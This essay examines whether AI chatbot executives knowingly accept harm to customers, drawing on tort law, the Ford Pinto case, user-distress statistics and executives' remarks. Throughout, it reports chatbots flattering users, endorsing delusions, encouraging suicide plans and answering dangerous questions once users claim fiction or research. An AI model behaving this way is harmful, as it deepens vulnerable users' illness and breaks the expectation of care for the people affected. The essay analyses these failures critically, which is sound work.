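# Do AI companies' executives knowingly accept harm to their customers?

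## What would it mean to knowingly accept harm to customers?

In lawsuits and public statements, users, bereaved families and former employees have accused AI chatbot makers of releasing products they knew would hurt some customers. The companies answer that no product is free of risk and that they act when they find a fault. Both statements can be true, because "knew" can describe several states of mind and an engineer may know something the chief executive does not.

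Executives knowingly accept harm to customers when they go ahead with a product or feature while aware that it will, or very probably will, harm some users, even if they don't want that harm. This definition covers both a carmaker who sells a sound car knowing that some buyers will crash it and one who sells a model whose fuel tank he has seen burst in tests. Much of the dispute about AI companies is over which of these carmakers their executives resemble.

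### Four states of mind

Suppose a company releases an update that makes its chatbot more agreeable. One user has a psychotic illness and has begun to distrust his medication. He tells the chatbot that his pills are poison, the chatbot agrees, and he stops taking them and ends up in hospital. The fault in the update is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when this means saying something false or acting against their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over this fault in 2025. How we judge the chief executive depends on what she was thinking when she approved the release.

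An executive who wants customers to come to harm acts with purpose. That would be a strange motive, and the accusations against AI companies do not depend on it.

She acted with knowledge if she didn't want to hurt anyone but was practically certain that the update would put some users in hospital, perhaps because a trial version already had. Civil courts treat this as very close to purpose. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal repeated the rule that a person intends both the results he desires and those he knows are "substantially certain" to follow.

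If she thought such injuries probable and deliberately did nothing to avoid them, she acted in conscious disregard of her users' safety. For example, her staff might have told her that the update went along with delusions in most of their tests, and she might have shipped it anyway, hoping nobody would be hurt. She need not have been certain that anyone would be hurt, or have known who it would be. The California Supreme Court applied this standard to a drunk driver in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979). A drunk driver has no particular victim in mind and usually hits nobody, but the court held that driving drunk can amount to malice if the circumstances show a conscious disregard of the probable danger.

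An executive is negligent if a danger to customers never occurred to her because nobody ran a test that a reasonably careful company would have run. Negligence can injure just as many people, but it is different from knowingly accepting harm because her fault was failing to find out about the danger.

A company may also owe compensation when nobody in it had a guilty state of mind. Under strict liability, a maker pays for injuries that a defective product causes, however careful it was. *Grimshaw* combined two suits over a fire in one Pinto, and the dead driver's family won theirs on strict liability alone. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a philosophical article about the Pinto, examines how far anyone can infer moral blame from a legal judgment. An award of compensation alone supports little inference about blame.

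### Numbers, defects and people

If a chatbot with 800 million users contributes to a serious injury for one user in a million, 800 people get hurt. Any executive can do this calculation before release, so she knows statistically that people will be hurt, but she does not know who they will be, what will go wrong for them or what change would prevent it. When companies say that no product is free of risk, they usually mean residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a maker has taken the precautions it judges reasonable.

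An executive may instead know about a specific defect, for example that this version of the chatbot endorses delusions, roughly how often, and in what sort of conversation. Knowledge about an identified person is narrower still, as when staff have read weeks of messages in which one account holder talks about suicide. The company could then do something for him in particular, and it can no longer explain a failure to act with a general remark about risk.

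Companies get from knowing the number to knowing the defect by investigating. One method is the A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. An A/B test can reveal a harm only if someone measures it. If the company counts only return visits, it will learn that users like the more agreeable version of a chatbot, but not which users stopped taking their medication. Another method is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it requires before release. A framework prompts someone to run tests and report the results, but only for the dangers it lists.

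A company that studies its product's risks can fare worse in court for having done so. The economist Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, put product-safety cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. Hindsight makes this worse for defendants. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, quotes a federal judge, Frank Easterbrook, on the injured plaintiff who comes to court as "a person, not a probability". Jurors who hear that the company knew someone would get hurt can easily come to think it knew this particular plaintiff would be.

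It may be fair to say that a company knew about a harm even when there is no proof that its chief executive did. Staff may hold all the pieces of a warning without anyone putting them together for the person who decides. General Motors sold cars for years with an ignition switch that it eventually linked to 13 deaths, and investigators found habits there that let everyone avoid responsibility. Viscusi describes two of them. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody meant to carry out. In the "GM salute", people folded their arms and pointed at one another.

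### The five claims

The accusation against AI executives is really a bundle of claims, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. In rising order of seriousness they are:

1. General foresight: the executive knows that mass use of the product will hurt some people.
2. Specific warning: someone warned the executive that this product harms users in this way.
3. Available remedy: the executive knew of a practical way to prevent or reduce the harm.
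4. Trade-off: the executive declined or delayed the remedy for the sake of growth, cost or speed.
5. Concealment: the executive told users otherwise.

Makers of almost any product that sells in the millions, including ladders, aspirin and bicycles, have general foresight that some customers will be harmed. This fits the literal definition of knowingly accepting harm, so an executive can truthfully admit to it, but the admission does little to show whether the executive did anything wrong. General foresight is grounds for blame by itself only if the product does so much harm for so little good that nobody should sell it.

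A specific warning gives the executive something to investigate. It doesn't prove guilt, because large companies generate warnings all the time and some turn out to be wrong. Whether the executive knowingly accepted harm depends heavily on who gave the warning, how severe the harm was and what the executive did next.

The remedy has to have been practical at the time. A chatbot that refused every question about medication would never tell anyone to stop taking it, but it would also be useless to the many people with ordinary questions about side effects. Defendants can fairly point to drawbacks of that kind.

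The trade-off makes the charge serious, although every manufacturer weighs safety against cost. In *Grimshaw*, the judge told the jury that the law did not require Ford to build the safest possible vehicle. People condemn the trade-off when the harm is severe, the remedy is cheap, and the company keeps the savings while its customers face the danger.

When a company conceals a danger, users lose the chance to protect themselves. A claim of concealment can also be true when the previous two claims are false, since a company may hide a danger it doesn't know how to fix.

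### California's legal test

California's rule on punitive damages is a useful standard because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there and some of the pending suits are in its courts. Other states, including Florida, have their own wording. To win punitive damages under California's *Civil Code section 3294*, a plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice means either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury or "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Fraud includes hiding a material fact in order to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise injure them.

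Under California case law, the injury must have looked probable, not just possible. Ford objected on appeal that the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether it disregarded the "possible results" of its conduct. Ford argued that almost any design decision would fail that test, because a safer alternative is nearly always possible. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the correct word was "probable", but found that the error had not harmed Ford's case. In *Woolstrum v. Mailloux*, a later California case, the judges quoted a summary: the defendant knew of the consequences, they were probably injurious, and the defendant deliberately failed to avoid them. Foreseeing harm only in general terms does not meet that standard, but ignoring a specific warning when a remedy was available may well meet it.

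The plaintiff must prove all this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must also have committed, authorised or ratified the act, or have knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. The plaintiff must prove that involvement to the same standard, according to the notes in the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*.

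The judges in *Grimshaw* defined managing agents as people whose decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy", whatever their job title, and two vice-presidents plainly qualified. A jury can therefore punish a company without finding that its chief executive knew anything, so a verdict against an AI developer would not by itself show whether its chief executive knowingly accepted harm to customers.

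### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968 as a small car that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Because of the car's styling, the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests, rear impacts at about 21 miles per hour punctured the tank. No federal standard for rear impacts was yet in force when the car went on sale in 1970. In May 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns.

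At trial the plaintiffs presented evidence for four of the five claims. Their evidence of a warning was the crash tests, and the engineer then running the testing programme admitted that the results had gone up to his superiors. Their evidence of a remedy was the price of individual changes, about $2 to $10 a car, and of a $15.30 package that would have kept the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miph. Harley Copp, a former executive who had been in charge of crash testing, gave evidence of the trade-off when he testified that the highest level of management knew of both the danger and the cheap fixes, and went ahead to save money. General foresight hardly needed proof. The punitive award rested on malice, so concealment was not part of the finding.

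In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge found the punitive award, some 44 times the compensation, excessive and cut it to $3.5 million, less than 0.05% of Ford's $7.7 billion net worth. The California Court of Appeal upheld that result in 1981 and wrote that there was "ample evidence" of malice. The test was easier for plaintiffs to meet than today's. The court refused to require clear and convincing evidence, but the legislature has since added that requirement, along with the words "despicable" and "willful".

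Most people who have heard of the Pinto remember something else, a memo in which Ford supposedly decided that it was cheaper to let customers burn than to spend $11 a car. That story comes from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which told readers that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because a cost-benefit analysis showed that acting sooner would not pay. The magazine printed the sums as Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

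| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | $137.5 million |

The figures are genuine, but they come from a memo about fuel leaking when vehicles roll over, not about the Pinto's rear end, as Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained in 1991 in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford wrote the memo to argue against a proposed federal rule. The 12.5 million vehicles were the whole American market, not just Fords, and the $200,000 was the cost of a death to society, not what Ford expected to pay in court. Ford's staff produced the memo in 1973, when the Pinto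 had been on the road for about three years, so it cannot have guided the design. Viscusi faults the analysis for valuing a life at roughly the income lost. The accepted measure is based on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, and by the time he was writing, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a life on that measure at $9.1 million.

Viscusi says that lawyers used the memo in court to make Ford look callous. The appeal judges relied on a different cost document, a report that Ford managers discussed in April 1971. It recommended waiting until 1976 to add protective fuel-tank linings, which would cost $4 to $8 a car, to save $10.9 million. This report is much better evidence of a trade-off than the memo, but it covered many Ford models, and its writers hoped that further engineering would make the linings unnecessary.

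Schwartz concluded from the trial record that a stronger bumper, a smooth axle housing and a reinforced rear, for about $9 in total, would have made the Pinto appreciably safer. He thought it plausible that Ford had rejected them because of the expense, knowing that more customers might die as a result. But Ford's defenders have a point about the overall danger. Figures from Schwartz that *Polishing up the Pinto* reproduces put the Pinto's rate of fatal accidents with fire at 7.0 a year per million cars, against 7.3 for small cars generally. A separate analysis by Ford found the Pinto about a fifth worse than its rivals for rear-end crashes with fire, although differences between the cars make that comparison shaky. A product can be ordinary in its total risk and still contain a defect that its makers knew about and left alone. An AI company that cites a low overall rate of harm has therefore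 responded to concerns about the harm it could foresee in general, but not to the charge that it ignored a specific warning.

### What counts as evidence

Evidence of what an executive knew varies widely in quality. The strongest evidence is the executive's own admission, since people seldom invent facts against their own interest, but it has to come first-hand. In the Pinto case, the court heard that a Ford vice-president had admitted knowing the test results, but it heard this from Copp, so the value of the admission as evidence depends on whether Copp's account was accurate.

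The next type of evidence is documents from the time, such as emails, test results and minutes, which nobody could shape to suit a later lawsuit. They show what someone wrote, but not necessarily who read it. In *Grimshaw*, the judges inferred that policy-making officials knew of one engineering report. Finding few damaging documents may also prove little. According to Viscusi, a General Motors memo told staff to keep words including "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" out of their reports, and company officials classed the faulty ignition switch as a matter of customer "convenience".

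Sworn testimony ranks below documents because memories fade and witnesses may hold grudges or want to protect their careers, but witnesses face cross-examination and penalties for lying. The reliability of press reports depends on their sources. Mother Jones misread a real memo and also suggested that 500 or more people had died in Pinto fires. The federal safety regulator later counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire up to mid-1977. An allegation in a legal complaint ranks lowest because it is one side's untested account. If the complaint quotes an internal email, though, the quotation is as strong as the email itself as evidence, once someone has seen the full email.

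Company replies belong on the same scale, and a denial under oath ranks well above a spokesman's statement. Court rulings also need to be read with care. Ford was appealing against a jury's verdict, so the appeal judges had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the people who had won. Their opinion puts the speed of the car that hit the Pinto at 28 to 37 miles per hour. It does not mention Ford's main argument at trial, which, as Schwartz pointed out, was that the car had been going more than 50. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the best fuel systems of the day would have failed at that speed.

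## How many users are harmed, and how much of that harm do the products cause?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people AI chatbots have harmed. Researchers have counted related groups, such as users who sound suicidal and patients whose medical notes mention a chatbot. Those counts include people who would have fared just as badly without the chatbot and people it helped.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

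The largest count is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these numbers of people:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
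| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week show at least one sign.

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what such conversations look like, checked them with clinicians, and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched. It calls the results initial estimates and warns that they may change materially. Because these conversations are so rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches them all but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,700 people per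 million, most of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms, but its post doesn't give their rate. The system must also miss people, since many users in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion in September. Neither the February update nor the May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gave new rates of distress. If the October 2025 rates still held at one billion users, 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning. But both the users and the models have changed since those rates were published.

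### From distress to harm

All of these figures count users in distress, regardless of whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. Mental illness exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are mentally ill. The 1.2 million would include a woman who told ChatGPT she planned to kill herself and then called her sister because it urged her to, as well as a man whose suicide plan it encouraged. The attachment figure comes closer to measuring an effect of the product, because nobody gets attached to ChatGPT without using it, but even those users may have been isolated before they started.

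To estimate how many distressed users the chatbot harms, we need to know how often it responds badly to them and how often a bad response leaves them worse off.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65%, both in challenging mental health conversations and in those about suicide and self-harm. Its post does not give the rate before the update, so the fall could be from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The difference matters a lot because more than half a million users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

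OpenAI published scores on more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health, chosen because its models were likely to handle them badly. The earlier version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 27% of the time and the updated one 92%. Because the test was hard by design, it doesn't follow that the earlier version failed 73% of distressed users. Still, a score of 27% means the model had a serious weakness in the conversations where a mistake was most dangerous.

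Outside researchers have found the same weakness, and some improvement. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT, in a study that Psychiatric News covered in March 2026. They judged that every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers too often to be clinically acceptable. Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. In August 2026 it reported that newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones, but still sometimes responded poorly when a user brought up suicide through fiction or role-play.

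How often a bad response leaves someone worse off is much harder to find out, and nobody has a good estimate.

### Altman's suicide arithmetic

In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, roughly estimated how many people talk to ChatGPT before killing themselves. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide kill themselves each week, so if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 a week may have talked to it beforehand (Fortune, 2025). "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, and he wondered whether ChatGPT could have said something better or been more proactive.

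His figure is slightly high. According to World Health Organization data, about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, which is about 13,800 a week, and a tenth of that is about 1,400. The 10% is roughly the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so the calculation is valid only if users kill themselves at the same rate as everyone else. Users differ from non-users in age, income and country, so the true number could be well above or below 1,400. Many of these people may never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

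The calculation also doesn't show how many deaths ChatGPT caused, because it would give the same answer for any product that a tenth of the world uses, even one that has no effect on suicide. To estimate the number ChatGPT caused, we need to know how much using it changes a person's risk of suicide.

If ChatGPT raises that risk by 1%, about 14 more users die each week, or about 720 a year. A 1% reduction would prevent about as many deaths. Either effect would be important but very hard to detect. A weekly count of around 1,400 deaths typically varies by about 37 through chance alone. Chance matters less over a year, because an extra 720 deaths is well over twice the typical random variation of about 270. But to detect those deaths, a researcher would have to know to within a fraction of 1% how many users would have died without ChatGPT. Altman's weekly total for the world was about 8% too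 high just from rounding, and death certificates don't list the apps that people used.

Altman was talking about people ChatGPT had failed to save. His estimate leaves out everyone who talked to ChatGPT about suicide and is still alive, some of whom it may have saved.

The same uncertainty arises in individual cases. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them, who might have been able to help, or she might have told nobody. In their lawsuit, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege a more direct link, saying that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment on the mental health lawsuits against it until the facts come out in court.

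### Heavy use and dependence

Loneliness and dependence are less severe than suicide but far more common, so they are easier to study. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of them in early 2025.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations, and surveyed 4,076 users. Only a minority of respondents thought of ChatGPT as a friend. The study also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them set off any given classifier rarely or never. The top tenth set off the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

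Average figures can be misleading if a small group of users accounts for most of the emotional use. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2% of them chat for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about a typical teenager, but if long sessions cause the harm, most of it will fall on the under 2% who have them.

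*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study in full. It was a randomised trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

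At the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, those who used a voice version were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who used text, although this advantage shrank with longer use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

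This last result does not establish that chatting caused harm, because participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more for the same reason. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for events during the month. The apparent benefit is just as doubtful, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that holidays or the season had made people less lonely. More than 60% of those recruited dropped out, and they may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

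The trial was also far too small to detect the most serious harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% a week, we would expect fewer than one of the 981 participants to show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people like the man mentioned in *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), who talked to a chatbot for up to 16 hours a day and came to believe that he was living in a simulated reality.

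### Cases found by journalists and doctors

In November 2025 the New York Times reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reporters mostly find people who come forward, or whose families do, so this count is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate.

Medical records are a better source because they cover a known group of patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, and two colleagues searched nearly 54,000 patients' psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of it. Petrova reports that 126 patients' notes contained a relevant mention, and that the researchers judged chatbot use might have harmed 38 of those patients. Delusions got worse in 11 cases. In six others, the chatbot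 seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories.

Zachary Bergson and colleagues ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looking only for psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use.

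The two studies found roughly similar rates. The Danish team found worsened delusions in about one patient in 4,900, and the Vanderbilt team found chatbot-linked psychosis in about one in 7,700. Both figures are probably too low. Doctors in the Danish system don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, and Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that his team was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". Neither figure measures how common the problem is among ChatGPT users in general, most of whom are not psychiatric patients.

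It's also uncertain how much of this illness the chatbots caused. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time, and Bergson's team found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. Among the 28 patients whose psychosis the team did link to chatbot use, they judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and had rarely set off new ones. Worsening an illness is still harm, but a patient who was already becoming ill might have deteriorated without the chatbot.

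Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had been spread evenly over the study. The researchers noted that this model was known for sycophancy, and the timing suggests that it may have contributed. But we would expect more cases in the later period even if GPT-4o had been no worse than the model before it, because ChatGPT's audience was growing and doctors were hearing more about the problem. ChatGPT went from about 400 million weekly users in early 2025 to more than 900 million a year later.

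*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the published reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair conclusion about case reports, which have no comparison group and often involve several causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for instance, the doctors thought the chatbot had affected their patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the primary cause of the illness.

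*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of real chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The logs came from people already known to have had delusions, so they cannot show how often this happens among users in general. Chatbots behave the same way in tests with simulated users, and psychiatrists have good reason to think that agreeing with a delusion strengthens it. This evidence makes a fairly strong case that chatbots have made some people's delusions worse. The case that they make healthy people psychotic is much weaker, and nobody knows whether they raise or lower the suicide rate.

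Better data may come from linking conversations to medical histories. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford have planned one of the first studies to do this with patients' chat logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### Evidence of benefit

Many people use chatbots for help with their mental health. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users said they did. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* quotes figures from the research organisation RAND of 13% for Americans aged 12 to 21 and 22% for those aged 18 to 21. Psychosis most often begins around ages 18 to 21, and 61% of the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, so a warning aimed at people with a diagnosis would not have reached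 many of them in time. But many young adults also have trouble getting treatment, so they may have a lot to gain from a chatbot that works.

The best evidence that chatbots can help users comes from products built for therapy. According to *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, studies suggest that Woebot and Wysa, which offer exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, may reduce depression and anxiety, though the evidence on conversational AI is preliminary. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list. Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by about half on average.

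Those impressive results don't carry over directly to ChatGPT. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot for therapy and had staff monitor its conversations for signs of danger. People on a waiting list also know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make any treatment look better by comparison. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the trials so far had not impressed him and that chatbots should be tested as rigorously as any other treatment. He is right about the standard, but it also applies to claims of harm, and no trial that rigorous has shown that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide.

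For general-purpose chatbots, the evidence of benefit is about as weak as the evidence of harm, and some of it comes from the same records. In addition to the 38 Danish patients whom chatbots may have harmed, Petrova reports 32 who had used them in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. These counts don't show that harm and benefit are about equal, because a doctor has more reason to record that a chatbot reinforced a patient's delusion than that it helped him sleep.

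Even if chatbots do more good than harm overall, their makers could still be to blame for harm they could easily have avoided. A safer version may keep most of the benefit. In May 2026 OpenAI said that new safety measures had improved ChatGPT's responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. One of these measures was to give ChatGPT short notes about warning signs from earlier chats. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes.

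### What an executive could learn from these numbers

An OpenAI executive who read these studies would know by early 2025 that the heaviest users were more dependent on ChatGPT, and by October 2025 that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning while using it. With that many vulnerable users and a model that sometimes responds badly, some will almost certainly come to harm. The executive could foresee this in general, but could not tell from these figures who had been harmed or whether ChatGPT had done more harm than good.

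However, executives can find out much more than outsiders can. To estimate its 65% improvement, OpenAI had to measure how often ChatGPT fell short before and after the update, so its staff had the rates that the public lacks. They can also test each new version on the same hard conversations before release and compare its results with the previous version's.

After release, an A/B test could show whether a change to the model affects how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Detecting a 10% relative fall from the rate of 0.15% would take a little over a million users in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience. A fall would not necessarily mean that fewer users were planning suicide, because a model that keeps referring people to a helpline may just teach them to stop mentioning it. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being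 and should opt in to them.

Deaths are much harder to study. Suppose OpenAI gave half of its 800 million users a version that lowered their risk of suicide by 1%, and learned of every death for a year. That half would have about 360 fewer suicides on average, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 270 between the two halves, so the trial would probably miss the effect. In reality, the company seldom learns what happened to a user who stops writing. It can't read every alarming conversation either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

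An executive who says that nobody knows whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate is telling the truth. But the company can test whether a particular version of ChatGPT tends to endorse delusions before releasing it, so the executive has no excuse for not knowing that.

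## What do AI leaders say about risk to users, and do their reasons hold up?

Leaders of AI companies seldom deny that their products will go wrong for some users. In most of their public remarks they admit only to general foresight, the mildest of the five claims, though Sam Altman has gone further. They give four reasons for going ahead anyway: real use reveals faults that tests miss, the benefits outweigh the harms, adults are entitled to choose their own risks, and a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. All four are reasonable arguments for offering chatbots to the public, but much weaker arguments for leaving a known fault in one.

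### What they have said about users

At the TED2025 conference on 11 April 2025, the host, Chris Anderson, asked Altman whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if its technology became a danger to the world. Altman replied that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's transcript. The remark has been much disputed. Altman was comparing today's AI with the far more powerful AI he expects, and had just said that the stakes would rise.

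The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Altman in June, presents the remark as a preference for release over "safety guardrails" and points out that Adam Raine died on the day Altman spoke. The guardrails charge is unfair, because Altman had just told Anderson that OpenAI checks its models for dangerous abilities before release. But the complaint is right that "the stakes aren't low" for users. Altman said on stage that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If the rate that OpenAI published that October already held in April, about 750,000 of them were showing signs of suicidal planning each week.

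Altman was more specific in his interview with Tucker Carlson on 10 September 2025, two weeks after Raine's parents sued. Besides estimating how many people talk to ChatGPT before killing themselves, he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that ChatGPT would refuse certain dangerous questions but might answer them if the user claimed to be writing fiction or doing medical research. He thought it reasonable to refuse minors, and perhaps people in "fragile mental places", even when they gave such reasons. This is a first-hand admission, so it supports the claims that he had a specific warning and an available remedy from that date. It doesn't show a trade-off, because he also said that OpenAI had been moving towards the change. When Carlson asked who made the decisions about ChatGPT's moral rules, Altman said "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me".

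In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman answered that almost a billion people used it and "some of them may be in very fragile mental states". He wrote that protecting them while keeping the product useful for everyone else "is genuinely hard". Landymore, in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, complained that Altman was almost dismissing the deaths as an inevitable result of popularity. Altman's reply left open whether ChatGPT had made some of those users worse. According to NDTV, he also said that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to the Autopilot system made by Tesla, Musk's car company.

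Musk has denied that his own chatbot does this kind of harm. Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026) quotes his sworn statement that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok", which he could not have known to be true of every user. He gave the deposition in September 2025 for his own lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Particle's *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides*. When the case came to trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, and Musk replied that reading such things "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". That may be true of people, but Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Grok does tend to post racist messages.

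Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed AI friends and therapists with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. "Every once in a while, something bad happens in a product," he said, and companies should design their products to minimise that. He was more worried that a company would decide in advance that some use is bad and so deprive people of something valuable. These remarks show only that he foresaw harm in general terms.

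Noam Shazeer, co-founder of Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, made the frankest case for speed. He told Sarah Wang of a16z, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company, that an AI doctor would take a long time to launch because it mustn't give false information, "but friends you can do really fast" (Shazeer and Wang, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, 2023). He wanted to push the technology ahead now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". He seems to have meant technical problems, such as the AI making things up, which he called a feature in entertainment. He compared an AI friend to a comic book. But he also said that many people used the product for hours a day, and people may confide in an AI friend, which they don't usually do with a comic book. This suggests that he had considered which products need care and wrongly excluded AI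 friends, which sounds more like negligence than knowing acceptance of harm.

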